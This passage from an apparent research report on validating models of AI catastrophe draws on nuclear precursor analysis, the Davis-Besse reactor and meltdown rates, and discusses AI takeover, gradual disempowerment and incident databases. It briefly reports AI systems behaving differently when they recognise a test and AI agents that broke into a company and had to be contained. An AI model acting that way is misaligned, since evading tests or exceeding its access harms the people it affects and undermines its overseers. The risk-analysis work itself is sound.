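Defenders of the decisive view can argue that it explains why a catastrophe would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and the fall of empires, usually because the survivors were free to rebuild. A hostile superintelligence could prevent rebuilding indefinitely, but it isn't obvious how unemployment, disinformation or inequality could, however much damage they cause.

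Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic is evidence that disruption can spread quickly, not that it can be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer, which is that even the worst regimes have needed human workers, officials and soldiers, and this limited how badly they could treat people and how long they could last. AI that replaced all of these people would remove that limit, even if no single system planned it.

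However, this answer requires AI that can do nearly everything people do, and defenders of the decisive view can reply that such AI might also be able to seize power. If so, gradual disempowerment could reach its end only in a world where a takeover was already possible. Their case is stronger if accumulation is slow, because there is more time for a takeover to happen first. If the chance of a takeover is 5 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is 21 percent when accumulation takes 30 years and 60 percent when it takes ten.

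Bales avoids this problem by assuming that change is slow enough for people to keep up and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. His argument therefore shows what could happen without a fast takeover, but not how likely that is. A slow catastrophe requires only that people or rival systems keep any AI system from taking over outright, not that every system be harmless.

The gradual and sudden views of catastrophe are closer than their names imply. In the equations for delegation, better AI moves the boundary between societies that drift towards full delegation and those that do not. The boundary may pass a society that has not changed its habits, and that society then begins to drift towards full delegation. Nothing visible happens at that moment, and it would count as decisive in Ord's sense only if nobody could reverse the drift afterwards.

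## Testing a model of a catastrophe that has not happened

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. Engineers can check a model of how machines wear out by running machines until they do, and they can compare a model of power grid failures with thousands of small cascading failures. Nuclear engineers have had less data. They calculate how often a reactor's core will overheat and be damaged, which has happened to very few reactors, and they have spent decades looking for ways to check the answer.

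### Scoring near misses

One way is to study precursors, events or conditions that complete part of the path to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme for this in 1979, after a review committee had urged it to learn more from the everyday troubles of real plants. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Plant owners report equipment failures and other unusual events. Reviewers screen 100 to 200 reports a year and drop about 85 percent of them.
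2. An analyst looks at the rest, often using simple worst-case assumptions to rule out minor ones.
3. For those that remain, the analyst takes a model of that particular plant, built from fault trees and event trees, and changes it to match what happened. Equipment that failed in reality also fails in the model, while everything else keeps its usual chance of failing.
4. The model then gives the probability that the core would have suffered damage.
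5. A second analyst checks the work, and the owner of any plant with a precursor has 30 days to comment.

If something has gone wrong, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If inspectors find a weakness before anything goes wrong, the score is the extra probability of core damage during the time the weakness existed. An event or weakness that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor.

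The score for a weakness therefore depends on how long it lasted. Suppose an accident that requires a certain pump happens once a century, and the only other safeguard fails 2 percent of the time. If the pump was unable to start for three months, the extra probability is roughly 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 1 in 20,000. Six months would double it. Analysts also search the plant's other reports, going back at most a year, for weaknesses that overlapped in time.

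The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, eight of which were weaknesses that had existed for between three months and a year. The programme found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk, which a simple count of near misses would not have shown.

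### The hole at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of the 2003 blackout. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 6.35 millimetres of stainless steel lining remained where 165 millimetres of carbon steel normally shields the vessel.

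The leak had probably lasted six to eight years and had left signs. Nuclear Engineering International also reported that FirstEnergy saw boric acid on the lid in 1998 but blamed a leaking flange. By 1999, air-monitor filters that normally lasted a month were clogging much sooner.

Later in 2002 the owner found two more problems, both dating from the plant's construction. After a large leak, pumps must return the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building to the core. Loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

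NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) calculated the combined effect of all three problems over one year. On the most likely path to core damage, the lid gives way and causes a large leak, the sump clogs, and the operators can't restore the flow:

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0042.

At a plant with a sound lid, the first number would have been about 0.000005. Other paths raise the total to the official figure of 0.006, or about 1 in 170. That is six times the threshold for a significant precursor, and the NRC's list to July 2024 contains no later event above that threshold.

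The figure is uncertain because nobody saw the cavity grow. The NRC asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier, combined their answers with estimates of how fast it could grow, and simulated how often the lining would have broken. Most of the alternative assumptions the NRC tested gave totals between 0.002 and 0.03.

A much narrower calculation in the same document shows how much a model can underestimate a risk by leaving things out. Cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid were a known danger in 2001. According to a report by campaign groups, hosted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear organisation, the NRC prepared an order to shut the plant by 31 December 2001 so that inspectors could look for cracks. It then shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February. The NRC's later analysis includes a six-week case that the NRC calls comparable to that decision. This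 case counts only the danger that a cracked nozzle might shoot out. The result is 0.000006, a thousandth of the official figure. The shorter period explains a factor of about 8. The remaining factor of about 120 comes from leaving out the cavity, the sump and the pumps.

A precursor can show that a model omits a path or underestimates how often an early step happens, but it can't confirm the probabilities of the later steps, which still come from the model. The same limit applies when analysts add up many scores to estimate how often accidents happen, as the NRC did with the precursors of 1980 and 1981. The NRC's report listed reasons why its estimate might be too low and reasons why it might be too high.

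### Calculated and actual meltdowns

Reactors have also run long enough for analysts to compare calculated accident rates with real accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC's model of Davis-Besse, without the three problems, gives about 1 in 16,000.

In *Global risk of radioactive fallout from major nuclear reactor accidents* (2012), Jos Lelieveld, Daniel Kunkel and Mark Lawrence counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years of civilian operation worldwide. That is one meltdown per 3,625 reactor-years, more than four times the rate in the Davis-Besse model.

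But three of those four meltdowns had the same cause, the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and the total is two if Fukushima counts as one accident. Lelieveld and his co-authors were interested in major releases of radioactivity, so they left out Three Mile Island, where the core partly melted in 1979 but little radioactivity escaped. A comparison with calculated core damage should include it. It is less clear whether to include the partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, because those reactors had designs that are now rare.

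If every reactor had the accident rate in the Davis-Besse model, 14,500 reactor-years would produce 0.91 accidents on average. The last column below gives the chance of at least as many accidents as actually happened.

| Accidents counted, to 2011 | Number | Reactor-years per accident | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 7,250 | 23% |
| Also Three Mile Island | 3 | 4,800 | 6.5% |
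| Also Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent | 6 | 2,400 | 0.04% |

The same calculated rate can look unremarkable or almost impossible, depending on which accidents are counted. A test of American models might also exclude Chernobyl, whose design no US utility ever used. Standard US reactors had had one meltdown in roughly 3,700 reactor-years by 2011, and the calculated rate gives a 21 percent chance of at least one over that many reactor-years.

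Suvrat Raju took a firmer view in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016). He concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's calculated rates with very high confidence, and that reasonable allowances for changing safety standards don't alter this conclusion. Omissions from the models probably explain at least part of the gap between the calculated rates and the record. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to its plant models only in December 2017, and in 2024 most still lacked fires and floods inside the plant.

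Even this rough comparison is unavailable for AI. Some 400 reactors add 400 reactor-years to the record every year, whereas the record for a worldwide AI catastrophe grows by only one year, because there is only one world to observe. Almost four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a constant hazard rate above 0.75 a year, and hardly anybody has proposed a rate that high.

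### Two models with the same first stage

Analysts can collect far more data on the early stages of a catastrophe than on the final stage. But models that make the same predictions about the early stages may make completely different ones about what follows.

Suppose that each of 50 similar systems loses an important safeguard at a rate of 0.1 a year and never regains it. In a "steady" model, a system without the safeguard fails at a constant rate of 0.02 a year. In a "delayed" model, damage has to build up first, so the system can't fail for five years after losing the safeguard, and then it fails at a rate of 0.5 a year. (The numbers are invented.)

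| By year | Safeguard lost, both models | Failed, steady model | Failed, delayed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 63% | 7% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 20% | 72% |

After three years, about 13 of the 50 systems have lost the safeguard. If none of the 50 has failed, both models are still possible. This outcome had a 67 percent chance under the steady model and a 100 percent chance under the delayed model, so it is slight evidence for the delayed model, which is much more dangerous. Measuring the rate of 0.1 more precisely wouldn't help to choose between the models.

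Observations from later in the process would distinguish the steady model from the delayed one. If an analyst could find ten systems that had lacked the safeguard for more than five years and watch them for another year, the steady model would give an 18 percent chance of at least one failure and the delayed model a 99 percent chance. The analyst could also measure whether damage grows after the safeguard is gone, or start an experiment partway through the process, as Sinha and colleagues did when they put artificial errors into a language model's history. Any such experiment on a catastrophe would have to stop before the catastrophe occurred.

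The same problem arose at a real nuclear plant, Davis-Besse. According to the report hosted by NIRS, inspectors had already found cracked nozzles at every other US plant of the same kind. Those findings showed that cracks were common, but somebody had to clean and inspect the reactor lid to learn how fast acid would corrode the steel around a leaking one.

### Partial tests for AI risk models

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show an AI risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes. The experts at their workshop did not resolve this dilemma, but they suggested several partial checks.

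In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input at a time and sees how much the result changes. If even a large change barely affects the result, an error in that input hardly matters. A related check is whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass both checks and still misrepresent the world.

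The sump at Davis-Besse shows how that can happen. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance that debris would block a sump at 1 in a million, and found that changing this by a factor of 100 made no difference. For a large leak at Davis-Besse, the NRC later used a chance of 1 in 5, which is 200,000 times as high. The effect also depended on the lid. With a sound lid, the debris added about 1 in a million to the yearly risk of core damage. With the corroded lid, different assumptions about the sump moved the total from 0.002 to 0.01 or more. An analyst who varied only the sump, over too narrow a range and assuming nothing else was wrong, would have concluded that it was unimportant.

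Controlled trials can test single steps of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues mention trials that measure how much better novice hackers do with unrestricted access to an AI model. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack from 10 to 30 percent. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 5 might succeed without AI and 15 with it. This result agrees with the assumption, but the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points. The trial would therefore give only a rough estimate for one step of one attack, against defenders who don't adapt.

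The workshop suggested keeping a list of every assumption in the model, with the evidence for it and the modeller's confidence in it. If a model assumes that a certain step needs an expert, and a new AI system lets beginners do it, the list shows which number to change. Incident databases, reports on attackers, and logs of how people use AI systems could all show that an assumption no longer holds, though an outside modeller may not have access to those logs.

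The experts also had doubts about the data. Tests of AI systems show whether a capability exists, but not how often people would use it to do harm, and some systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers may publicise their successes more readily than their failures. Estimates of the damage from one incident can vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to check a model against past incidents. It will also get harder to estimate how much AI adds to cyberattacks, because analysts need to know what attackers achieve without AI, and there may soon be few attacks of that kind left to study.

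### AI incident databases as a source of precursors

AI's closest equivalent to the NRC's reports is a set of public databases. Volunteers and editors of the AI Incident Database collect reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near harm in which AI allegedly played a part. Kevin Paeth and co-authors reviewed more than 750 of its incidents in 2024, and Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new ones for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database by type and severity of harm, so it adds detail about known incidents but is not an independent count.

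Precursor analysis requires knowing how long a weakness existed, and the databases hold little information about this. The AI Incident Database gives each incident a single date in its main record, which suits a crash better than a fault that went unnoticed for months. The OECD's monitor depends on news stories, which usually begin when somebody notices the harm. For example, a date of 11 July for the Hugging Face breach would leave out the nine days before OpenAI moved to contain its agents.

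The OECD distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. But incident databases and laws differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident, according to an OECD finding cited by Gomez and colleagues. In one of their ten cases, a platform for AI agents exposed its database. The actual harm scored 2 or 3 on their five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the vulnerability. An incident database that rates only actual harm would place this case near the bottom.

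These sources also don't record how much AI was in use. If the use of AI doubled between 2023 and 2024, a 56 percent rise in incidents would mean that incidents per use fell by 22 percent. If use stayed level and journalists paid more attention, the rise would reflect only the extra coverage. The NRC can calculate a rate per reactor-year because it knows which reactors are running, but no public source gives a comparable total for AI systems.

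Even a perfect record of near misses would not be enough for a precursor analysis, which also needs a model of how each event could lead to an accident. The NRC's analysts use a model of the whole plant for this. To score the Hugging Face breach similarly, an analyst would need the probability that agents which had broken into one company would then do something catastrophic, and nobody has a tested figure for that. The information may also be split between organisations. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer might see its model help somebody with a weapon, but not what that person does next.

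The databases still have a more modest use. A single well-documented case can prove that a step somebody thought impossible has happened, as the cavity at Davis-Besse did, even without the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

### Whether more detail makes a model better

With data this poor, a model with many stages could be worse than a plain guess. Suppose an expert can estimate the yearly risk of some catastrophe to within a factor of 10. A staged model instead multiplies four numbers, each known to within a factor of 3. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is accurate to within a factor of about 9, hardly better than the guess. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. Experts at the workshop warned about this false precision.

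The reply is that the expert's guess has the same gaps, but they are hidden, because whoever guesses must also have some view of how likely each step is. A trial can improve one of the model's four numbers this year, whereas the only direct test of the guess is the catastrophe. This reply seems right to the extent that somebody runs the trials. A stage that nobody can measure, even in principle, adds little to the model beyond an opinion.

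Jackson and colleagues recommend using several imperfect models and comparing their results, as weather forecasters do. Models that give different estimates of the damage may still show that the same precaution would prevent the most, and a government often needs only the ranking. Both models of the 50 systems, for instance, support restoring lost safeguards within five years, but only in the delayed model would this prevent every failure.

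Agreement of this kind is weak evidence if the models' estimates come from the same source. Before the discovery at Davis-Besse, all of the NRC's models of pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, used the same 1 in 20,000 chance of a blocked sump, a figure taken from a 1989 study of a single plant in Tennessee. A 2002 study for the NRC examined how debris would behave in 69 such reactors and concluded that blocked sumps could raise the total risk of core damage at least tenfold at many of them.
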